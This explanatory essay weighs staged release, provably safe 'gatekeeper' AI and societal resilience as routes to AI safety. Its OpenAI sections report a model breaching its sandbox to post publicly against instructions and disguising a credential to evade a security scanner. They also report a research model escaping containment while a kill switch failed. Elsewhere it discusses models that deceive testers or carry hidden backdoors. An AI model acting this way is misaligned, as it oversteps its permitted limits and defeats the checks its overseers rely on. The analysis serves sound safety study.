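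The policy has limits that its critics sometimes leave out. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones, and accepts that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might test the model in a secure setting, confine it to a restricted environment, allow only trusted users, or release the model's outputs but not the model itself. It also plans to use redundant safeguards.

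OpenAI gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as its example of the older, more cautious approach. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company and took part in the discussions about that release, objected publicly. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI first withheld the full model because it feared misuse, and let a few news outlets try a demonstration. It later released a partial version, and the full model some months after that. Brundage said this was already iterative deployment, with OpenAI sharing lessons at each step, and that "none of it" rested on expecting a sudden break.

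Brundage's larger worry was that if OpenAI remembers its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, its staff may come to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they delay anything, and otherwise "just keep shipping". OpenAI learned that GPT-2 was a weak model partly by releasing it in stages, so the harmless outcome is not evidence that the stages were unnecessary.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a good deal from their predecessors. Downer found that the safety of airliners also depends on manufacturers keeping each new design close to the last. Even if a company's products become steadily more useful over the years, they can still differ sharply from one release to the next.

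### From internal use to withdrawal

A staged release usually begins inside the company. A small group of staff use the model on real work in a sandbox, which is a computing environment that limits what the model can reach. They look for behaviour missed by earlier evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. If the company finds nothing serious, it gives limited access to trusted outsiders, or offers a restricted version, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

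Throughout the release, people or other programs monitor records of what the model does, and someone must have the power to interrupt it. The developer turns each new fault into an evaluation, changes the model or its safeguards, and tests again. It then widens access if the results meet its criteria, which it should ideally have set beforehand. Sometimes the results fall short. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

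If a serious fault appears later, the developer can withdraw the model or return users to an older one. This works only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Withdrawal also cannot undo what the model has already done. For this reason, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

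Chaudhry's complaint is weaker against internal use, which exposes fewer people. But internal use is not a safe first stage for a critical try.

### The long-running model of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI went through most of this procedure with a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and the company let a limited group of its own staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what went wrong: the model often kept trying when the sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models had generally stopped and returned to the user.

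In one case, OpenAI staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat. But the model followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its work on the public site. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. The company quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

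In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past it. OpenAI concluded that it was a mistake for its safeguards to approve or block actions one at a time, because a series of individually acceptable actions could add up to something nobody would have approved.

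The company paused access and made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. It found that models which improved on these also behaved more safely in use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, after finding that models tended to lose track of them during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause the work and alert the user.
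- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited internal access to the model, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

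The rerun is limited evidence that the safeguards work, because OpenAI drew the test cases from the same incidents that had guided the repairs. They could not show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. The model also behaves partly at random, so it might not have attempted the same thing twice. OpenAI gives no counts. One of the misses it rated as minor was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The severity was low partly by luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

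Supporters of staged release can fairly say that the procedure worked. The company found the faults while few people had access, stopped, fixed them and restarted cautiously. The episode also fits Marks's suggestion about early, clumsy misbehaviour. People could tell what the model intended when it disguised the credential, because it wrote openly, in both its messages to the user and its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the scanner.

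For Yudkowsky's side, the same facts show that checks before use were not enough. OpenAI agrees, and writes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. The important difference was the model's persistence, which grew out of ordinary progress in working for longer and led it to search for weaknesses instead of harmlessly giving up. Gradual progress in ability had produced a new kind of behaviour. OpenAI could learn from it because the model was not trying to prevent correction and could not have done so for long. Neither condition would hold for a stronger system that concealed its purpose, and the July account contains no evidence about how the procedure would cope with one.

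Later events that year made the first stage look less secure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in one of its evaluations broke into another company's systems in July. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter that controlled its internet connections, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The kill switch failed, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. The company could still stop and investigate, as the case for trial and error requires. But the model had escaped during training, before its release even to staff, so developers who rely on staged release also need to contain systems before the first stage.

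## The case for mathematical guarantees before release

Dalrymple and colleagues, unlike supporters of staged release, want the main evidence of safety to come before a dangerous system acts. Their 2024 proposal, guaranteed safe AI, calls for that evidence to include a number, such as an upper limit on the chance of serious harm, and the reasoning behind it. The group includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already go through rigorous certification, and argue that AI systems able to do as much damage should meet standards at least as strict.

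Downer found that aircraft certification relies on decades of service records. A new kind of AI system has no such records, and Dalrymple and colleagues would rely instead on an explicit mathematical model of the world in which the system will act.

### What tests leave open

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests find real faults, but argue that a test which finds none proves little. They point out that users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Someone who tampered with a model during training could also plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and use cryptography to make it extremely hard to find.

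Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, explains the gap more formally. An evaluation samples a model's answers to a finite list of questions, but users will ask other questions. They will also build programs that call the model repeatedly and feed its answers back to it, which multiplies the possibilities again. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. They bring more ingenuity than a fixed list, but they can't try everything either. Dalrymple would prefer a statement of this form:

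For every starting condition C in the set I, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p.

Here the set I contains all the plausible conditions the system might face, and it can be infinite. Nobody can test every member of an infinite set, but a proof can cover them all, just as a few lines of algebra can establish something about every whole number.

Tests can also produce numerical estimates of risk, but only on the assumption that the system will be used in conditions similar to those of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate on similar roads is probably low. Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, which would make the test miles a poor guide to the later failure rate. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between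 the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to change its own surroundings, so they think developers should assume a shift will happen. A deceptive system could cause a worse problem by recognising when it is being tested and behaving well only then.

A proof also depends on assumptions, since it applies to a description that may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs requires developers to write those beliefs down so that regulators and outside experts can challenge them. This is an advantage over test results, whose assumptions usually stay unstated, but the written assumptions can still be false.

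### A model, a specification and a verifier

One of the proposal's three parts is a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it could show that slightly blurring a photograph never changes the label an AI system gives it. Proving that an instruction to an insulin pump won't harm the patient also requires a description of the pump and the patient.

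Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have checked the whole model, and at level 4, the model follows rigorously from the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can combine models from different levels, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

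The model can include probabilities where they are known and, where they aren't, list everything that might happen and require the proof to hold in each case. For example, a model for a self-driving car can allow for a pedestrian stepping in any direction, without predicting which. Allowing for more possibilities makes the model less likely to leave out the one that occurs, but the car may then have to drive so cautiously that it is hardly useful.

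Doubt about the model also limits what a proof can deliver. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification whenever the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that over n steps the system will really meet the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.01%, this gives about 90% for 1,000 steps. The proof may be flawless, but it supports no more confidence than that.

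Some critics think the world is too complex for any model of it to be accurate enough to support a guarantee. Proponents answer that AI systems can seriously threaten humanity only if they can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require a world predictable enough to model. This answer is incomplete, because an attacker needs a good model only of the most predictable plan available, while a verifier has to cover every plan.

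The second part is the specification. Dalrymple's programme document gives an example that amounts to this:

P(someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

This requirement is precise once someone has defined "harmed", but it shows how easily a specification can omit something. A system that does nothing always satisfies it, even if its job was to stop a power cut from spreading, so the developer would need a second requirement that the system do its job.

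Broad concepts are harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system might satisfy that measure and still cause harm.

Narrow requirements are more promising than broad ones. Proposed examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. It can also help to specify the behaviour of a whole system rather than each part. For example, an engineer can write a formula for a car keeping its distance from people, even though no one can write one for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

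The third part, the verifier, checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model. Ideally it produces a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small, trusted program can check. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite a checker for Metamath, a widely used formal language, with only 300 lines of code. People can let an AI system they don't trust search for the proof, because the checker will reject a false proof regardless of its source.

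### How strong the guarantee is

The word "guaranteed" covers several kinds of result, which differ a good deal in strength.

| Kind of result | What it establishes, if the world model is right | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof | The system never violates the specification | Nothing within the model |
| Sound bound | The probability of a violation is no higher than a stated figure | Whether one of the permitted violations will occur |
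| Search with known coverage | How much of the range of possible situations the search has covered | What happens in the rest |
| Estimated bound | An estimate that approaches a correct limit as computing time grows | How far the estimate is from that limit today |

The paper includes the estimated bound for cases in which nobody can find a proof or formally define the behaviour they want. But it also ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and requires one of the top three levels, which correspond to the first three rows of the table, for strong guarantees. An estimate that would become correct after unlimited computing time may be badly wrong when a company has to decide whether to release a product. A law requiring a "quantitative guarantee" would need to specify which kind.

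Dalrymple and colleagues also argue for guarantees on practical grounds. A company has to pay for thorough testing again with every new model. Once researchers have built good specifications and efficient verifiers, checking the next system against them should cost much less, so companies would have less reason to cut corners. Rival companies or countries could also check one another's certificates without trusting one another. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which states were willing to ratify partly because they could verify compliance.

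### How a gatekeeper works

A developer can try to verify an entire AI system before deployment, so that no one has to check its actions one by one. For a large neural network this is very difficult. The alternative is to put a gatekeeper between the system and the world. A gatekeeper is a verified component that lets an AI system's proposed action through only if it is shown to meet the specification. Dalrymple describes a version that works as follows:

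1. The AI system proposes an action.
2. The verifier uses the world model to check that the action is safe, and that a simple backup controller could still bring everything to a safe state afterwards.
3. If the verifier finds a proof in time, the action goes ahead.
4. If it finds none, or runs out of time, the backup controller takes over.

The fourth step is safe because in the second step the verifier allowed the previous action only after showing that the backup could handle whatever followed. The backup only needs to be simple enough to verify, not clever or efficient.

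Switching the AI system off is not always an adequate backup. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which would be dangerous if its controller stopped working on the road, so the backup would have to bring the car to a halt somewhere safe. They recommend monitoring whether events match the world model and handing over to the backup if they don't. A developer could also license the system for a limited period, so that it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again.

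Dalrymple often uses "gatekeeper" for a larger process in which AI systems also help write the world model and the specification. These assistants would have roughly human-level abilities, and people would review every change they proposed. The system that acts in the world could be far more capable than people, because its safety would depend on the proof rather than on anyone's understanding of how it works.

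### A battery that must not overheat

Suppose an AI system decides when to charge a large battery, buying electricity when it is cheap. The specification is that the battery must never exceed 60 °C. The world model has two rules: charging for one step raises the temperature by at most 2 °C, and idling for one step lowers it by at least 1 °C. The gatekeeper permits charging only when the temperature is 58 °C or below. Otherwise it switches to the backup, which is to let the battery idle.

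T(n) is the battery's temperature after n steps, and we assume the battery starts at 60 °C or below. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true at the start and that, if it is true at any step, it is also true at the next.

- **Start:** T(0) ≤ 60 by assumption.
- **Next step, if the battery charges:** the gatekeeper must have allowed it, so T(n) ≤ 58. Then T(n + 1) ≤ 58 + 2 = 60.
- **Next step, if the battery idles:** T(n) ≤ 60, so T(n + 1) ≤ 60 − 1 = 59.

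The temperature is therefore at most 60 °C after every step, however long the system runs.

The proof does not depend on the AI system's goals, training or intelligence. Even if the system requested charging at every step, through stupidity or malice, the battery would stay within the limit. The proof also does not show that the AI system does its job well. A gatekeeper that never allowed charging would be just as safe, but this one is more useful because, even at 60 °C, two idle steps cool the battery to 58 °C, when charging can resume.

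Now suppose the temperature sensor reads 3 degrees too low. The battery is at 59 °C, but the sensor shows 56 °C, so the gatekeeper allows charging. The battery warms to 61 °C, but the sensor shows 58 °C, so the gatekeeper allows charging again. The gatekeeper stops further charging only when the battery has reached 63 °C and the sensor shows 60 °C.

The proof is correct, but it describes a gatekeeper that acts on the true temperature, while the real one acts on a sensor reading. An engineer who knew that the sensor might read up to 3 degrees low could restore the guarantee by adding this error to the world model and lowering the threshold to a reading of 55 °C. But the engineer has to know about the error and its maximum size. A monitor that compared two independent sensors might also detect the problem, unless both had the same fault.

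The error matters more if the AI system is hostile. A system that charges only when electricity is cheap might rarely bring the battery near the limit, but one trying to damage it could keep asking to charge, and the battery would reach 63 °C without the system having to defeat the gatekeeper.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research in California, made a stronger claim in September 2023, before they joined the larger group behind guaranteed safe AI. They argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AGI, because even a superintelligence cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

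They would build the guarantee into equipment as well as software. Chips would not run any program unless it carried a proof that it met the required rules, an idea that George Necula developed for ordinary software in the 1990s. Other machines would make similar checks. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus and try to release it from drones. The chip would not run an uncertified AI system, the DNA synthesiser would not make the virus without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly. The attack would have to get past all of these checks.

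Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only mathematical proof is enough to establish that a powerful AI system is safe. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Even the largest computer has a finite number of possible states, and they conclude that if a safety property of such a machine has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI system may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. They add that people can't safely rely on other kinds of evidence, because a clever adversary can manipulate evidence and beliefs but not a valid proof.

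The first step is sound for a complete formal description of a computer, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the proof. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Proofs can often avoid checking states one by one, as the battery proof does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a short proof. The theorem also covers only what the description includes, so no proof about the original model could have revealed the battery's faulty sensor.

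Tegmark and Omohundro also make two claims that need different support. The first, that only proof can guarantee safety, is close to true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. The second, that proof is probably the only way to avoid an existential risk, is a prediction that powerful systems will find and exploit any remaining weakness and that no combination of other defences will stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares are just as pessimistic about those other defences, but they don't think proof would solve the problem either.

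The larger group, Dalrymple and colleagues, was more cautious in 2024. They recommended a mix of methods that includes ordinary evaluations, and accepted that guaranteed safe AI may not be the only source of quantitative guarantees. Researchers might instead learn to extract readable rules from a trained network and prove properties of those rules directly, without a separate world model.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from December 2023, Tegmark said that AGI without quantitative safety bounds "should be illegal", just as a company may not sell a drug without figures for how many people will suffer side effects. The comparison supports making developers responsible for producing evidence of safety. It gives less support to requiring mathematical proof, because drug companies get their figures from clinical trials, which test the drug on a sample of people.

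### Extracting verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover useful methods, then translate those methods into ordinary software that a computer can verify. They consider the inner workings of today's large language models too messy to verify directly. In the 2023 talk, Tegmark described a small demonstration in which he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then extracted the network's method as a Python program, and they proved in the verification language Dafny that the method correctly adds any two numbers, including those absent from the training data.

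In a second talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) reported progress on larger tasks. When people supplied both the program and its specification, AI systems found the proof in 96% of cases, compared with 68% a year earlier. When people supplied only the specification and the AI system had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in the programming language Rust and 27% in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Tegmark expected these rates to rise quickly. A failed attempt wastes effort but isn't dangerous, because the checker rejects it. The rates don't measure whether the specifications were the right ones.

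It is also unclear how much of a network's knowledge anyone can turn into code. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, noting that people can write down some of what they know while cats can write down nothing. He said that if a scientist invented a new way to steer a rocket, we would ask for the program and verify it rather than put the scientist on board to steer. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an international agenda for safety research that Tegmark helped to write, uses a similar example to show the limits. A physicist could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that reproduces how the physicist recognises their own mother. Many valuable uses of AI are closer to recognising a face than to steering a rocket. The agenda also states that, with the methods of 2025, formal techniques could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced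 systems would behave.

### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest practical attempt to build gatekeepers has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The plan had three parts: a common language and software for writing world models and checking proofs, AI systems trained to use them, and trials on real tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple wanted at least one organisation to put a gatekeeper into regular use.

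Dalrymple also hoped that successful trials would persuade the world's leading developers to use their most powerful systems only behind such safeguards until society had strong enough defences against rogue AI. In his simplified model of their rivalry, they would have reason to agree if this period lasted less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted ones.

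In November 2025 ARIA was about to choose a team to train specialised AI systems for the programme, but it cancelled the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the same abilities. When he told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The agency moved the £18 million set aside for the training into the software tools.

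According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then cancelled the next funding call for projects that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan had depended on the possibility that developers would not make dangerous, general-purpose AI openly available, and ARIA believes rapid progress has ruled this out. Existing projects could continue to their planned end. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

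In the new programme document, published in May 2026 under the old title, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and concentrates on making society more resilient. The programme now aims to help large groups of AI agents write software and prove it correct, beginning with security-critical code. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American military programme had shown that verified components could withstand determined attacks, but the proofs took a lot of expert labour, which Ammann hopes AI will now supply.

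Ammann acknowledges that this still depends on trustworthy AI to some extent. A checker can catch a false proof, so the agents that write proofs don't need to be honest. But as machines take over more of the proving, the remaining risk moves into the specifications and assumptions. An agent that helps to write those could leave something out, and the checker could not detect the omission. Ammann therefore lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

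The results so far are mostly foundational. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and begun developing tools with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work, some of it finished, on subjects such as certificates for AI agents and ways to combine different kinds of models. The agency is still accepting applications from teams that want to build verified security software. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and because the trials were cancelled, it is much less likely to show by then that a gatekeeper can run something like a power grid both safely and profitably.

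The change of plan reflects a problem with adoption. It is not evidence that gatekeepers fail technically, since ARIA cancelled the trials before they could test this. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems that developers choose, or are forced, to put behind it. Verified software in a water plant can help protect the plant from any attacker, including an AI system whose developer never agreed to use a gatekeeper.

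## The case for making society able to absorb failures

ARIA's turn towards stronger defences draws on an older idea that people stay safe mainly by limiting damage and recovering from it, because nobody can foresee every failure. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for it at length in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do harm, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thinks society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but that resilience usually works better.

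### Trial without error

Wildavsky had worked out much of the argument by April 1979, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist*, he answered people who wanted a guarantee against harm before anyone tried a new technology. "Trial without error is no trial at all," he wrote, adding that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

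Wildavsky also thought that demanding guarantees could make society less safe. People can imagine endless harms, so ruling them all out is expensive. Small producers can't afford it, and large organisations with uniform methods replace them. Unexpected failures then happen on a large scale, when society has already spent on prevention what it needed for recovery. He wanted to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous failures and rely on variety for the rest. He defended nuclear power on this basis, but said he would want to limit it if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry.

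In *Risk and Safety*, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience depends on general resources such as wealth, knowledge, energy and communications, which help with problems nobody predicted. They cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income improves a 45-year-old factory worker's safety about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

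Wealth and safety go together, but this doesn't show whether resilience or anticipation deserves the credit. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky's book, repeats his comparison of two earthquakes: Los Angeles lost few people in 1971, while a slightly weaker earthquake in Managua killed thousands the following year. But rich cities are protected partly by their building codes, which are a form of anticipation. The sociologist James Short makes a similar objection in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a review of *Searching for Safety*. He argues that public health improved partly because governments monitored it more actively than Wildavsky would seem to favor. He adds that Wildavsky counts total benefits and harms but pays little attention to who suffers from the errors.

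Wildavsky's argument applies to AI only where a failure would damage part of society and leave the rest able to respond. He recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses", and he argued in his "rule of sacrifice" that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Others can learn from a bankrupt company or a ruined crop, but a failed critical try would leave no one to learn from it.

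### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that most AI failures will be of this kind. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* was published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They expect AI systems to become more capable, but argue that the danger comes from how much power the systems have, and that people can limit it.

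They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are costly. They had earlier studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that tests miss. A sepsis prediction tool sold by the health-records company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already identified.

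This example also counts against them, since hospitals were using the tool before its weakness became known. Reports from 2026 suggest that caution may be declining in other fields too. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that power grids and factories are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where software acts directly on physical equipment. He says that pressure from boards and investors is reducing the time for testing. Lee's company sells monitoring for such systems, and he is describing early adopters. According to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, current uses range from dashboards to balancing electrical load in real time, and groups of AI agents have recently started to support decisions. Even if adoption is slow on average,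 a few badly placed early adopters might be enough to cause a cascading failure.

The other main claim in *AI as Normal Technology* is that the best defences often lie outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief trying to steal passwords. Training it to refuse would block honest users and barely slow the thief, who can split the job into innocent-looking pieces. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on the same kind of protection if an AI system pursued goals its developers never intended, because a well-defended power station is harder to attack whatever the attacker's motive.

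They prefer methods from older engineering, such as automatic cut-offs, spare components and designs that make actions reversible, to having a person approve every action. They think the person would end up approving everything automatically, or a competitor would drop the check to save money. They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would be taken out of service long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system could still escape notice, but they call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect AI to help detect it.

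Their successor essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026), puts more weight on how fast AI is advancing. In it they announce a research organisation called STABL and say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first tests, leading agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers rejected. They still think the pace of social change will depend more on people and institutions than on capabilities.

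Alignment is only one part of the defence they want, and they call resilience "the most neglected component today". This is partly because they forecast that highly capable models will be widely available, in which case potential targets will have to protect themselves. They also complain that AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics both treat capability as the only thing that matters, so the critics think of little except slowing it down.

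### When infrastructure and AI depend on each other

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky apply this concern to critical infrastructure in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper published on 3 December 2026. They argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe to rely on. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The consequences of a failure depend on where the AI model is used. A bank customer might get a needless fraud alert, while a failure in a water company's controls might leave taps dry.

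AI is becoming essential to running electricity grids, transport and communications, and it needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications to work. Suppose a grid operator uses an AI system to plan how to restore power after a blackout, and the system runs in a data centre on the same grid. The data centre's generators have fuel for two days. If the repairs take three, the operator loses the planning system while still needing it. An engineer who examined only the operator's dependence on the AI system, or only the data centre's dependence on the grid, could think it harmless. None of the blackouts described in the Carnegie paper happened this way.

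Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which leaves fewer chances for people to step in during an emergency or to reverse the change later. Once a utility has rebuilt its operations around AI and let its experienced staff go, going back may cost more than anyone will pay. They therefore want governments and companies to act now, while investors are still putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and can add protection as they build. In 2024 the same three researchers warned about society's dependence on a handful of cloud computing companies. They say several large outages since then have confirmed this warning, though the outages are only indirect evidence about AI.

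A related proposal is to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would give the sector access to federal security resources. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in a report that one attack on AI companies or their computers could spread through many industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

### Keeping a failure small

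Manual fallback is the simplest protection. Lee asks whether operators could run their plants by hand, or with older systems, if an AI supplier went out of business overnight. A fallback that is never practised is little help, because people who never run a plant by hand forget how. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI designed for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles in cascading failures, which go beyond what its training assumed. They would limit how much such systems may do without people. A crisis is a kind of distribution shift, so operators are most likely to have to take over from the AI when the work is hardest.

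Separation stops a fault in one system from reaching others. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each program only the access its task requires. An AI system that forecasts electricity demand has to read meter data, but it doesn't need to be able to open a circuit breaker. Separation is less convenient, however. Operators have spent some thirty years connecting their control networks because connected systems are more efficient, and many of the gains they hope for from AI depend on connecting more.

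Having several suppliers helps if they fail at different times. Suppose a utility can use either of two AI services, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down together for

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both services run on the same cloud provider, and its outages cause all their failures, the utility has neither for about three and a half days a year. Two brand names can therefore conceal a common-mode failure. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about rules that would restrict advanced AI to a few companies. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds its weakness can exploit them all, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

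Extra protection can also do harm. In *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), Wildavsky and Nichols warned that the safety systems in nuclear plants may interfere with one another, so adding more is often a poor way to make a plant safer.

Recovery goes better when people have practised it and can see what happened. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky, one of the three Carnegie researchers, wants operators to map and stress-test the systems that AI runs on, so that the failure of one component doesn't bring down the rest. Lee reports that industrial companies with thorough monitoring contained ransomware, which locks up a victim's data for money, in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. Companies that monitor well probably do other things well too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to monitoring. But monitoring also matters for trial and error, because a company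 that restores its service without finding the cause learns nothing from the failure. Lee finds that many operators already can't work out what caused an incident, and AI adds another layer of automatic decisions to untangle.

Many of these measures have little to do with software. A valve that someone can turn by hand, for example, works whatever has happened to the network. In its *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a 100-day project on AI threats to services that keep people alive, the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology expects that useful solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity. The OT Cyber Coalition wants the United States to make the resilience of industrial operations a central aim of its AI security policy. Its November 2026 report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, is based on discussions with nearly 70 people from industry and government.

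### Could these defences stop a capable adversary?

Unlike accidents, attackers look for the weakest point. In the supplier example, an intelligent adversary would try to make both services fail together. It might corrupt the backups months before attacking, or wait until the engineers who could run the plant by hand were on strike. Human attackers already prepare patiently, and Lee says one group, which Dragos calls Kamacite, spent months mapping the control loops of American infrastructure. Practising for known attacks would help little against the unforeseen methods that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from a superintelligence. Defenders also increasingly use AI, so Carlsmith's worry about AI guards joining the hackers applies here too.

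In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) doubt that society can cope even with less dramatic shocks. They argue that people find destructive uses for a new technology sooner than constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building, and that institutions no longer close this gap as reliably as they once did. Their examples include social media and junk food, whose harms have built up slowly. These examples show that institutions can be slow to respond, but they are weaker evidence of how a utility would handle a sudden failure.

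People can support resilience even if they reject the idea of AI as a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the belief that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". Yet its author thinks the policy conclusions may be right, since stronger attackers make it more urgent to strengthen defences. Better defences could also postpone the first critical try, though nobody knows for how long.

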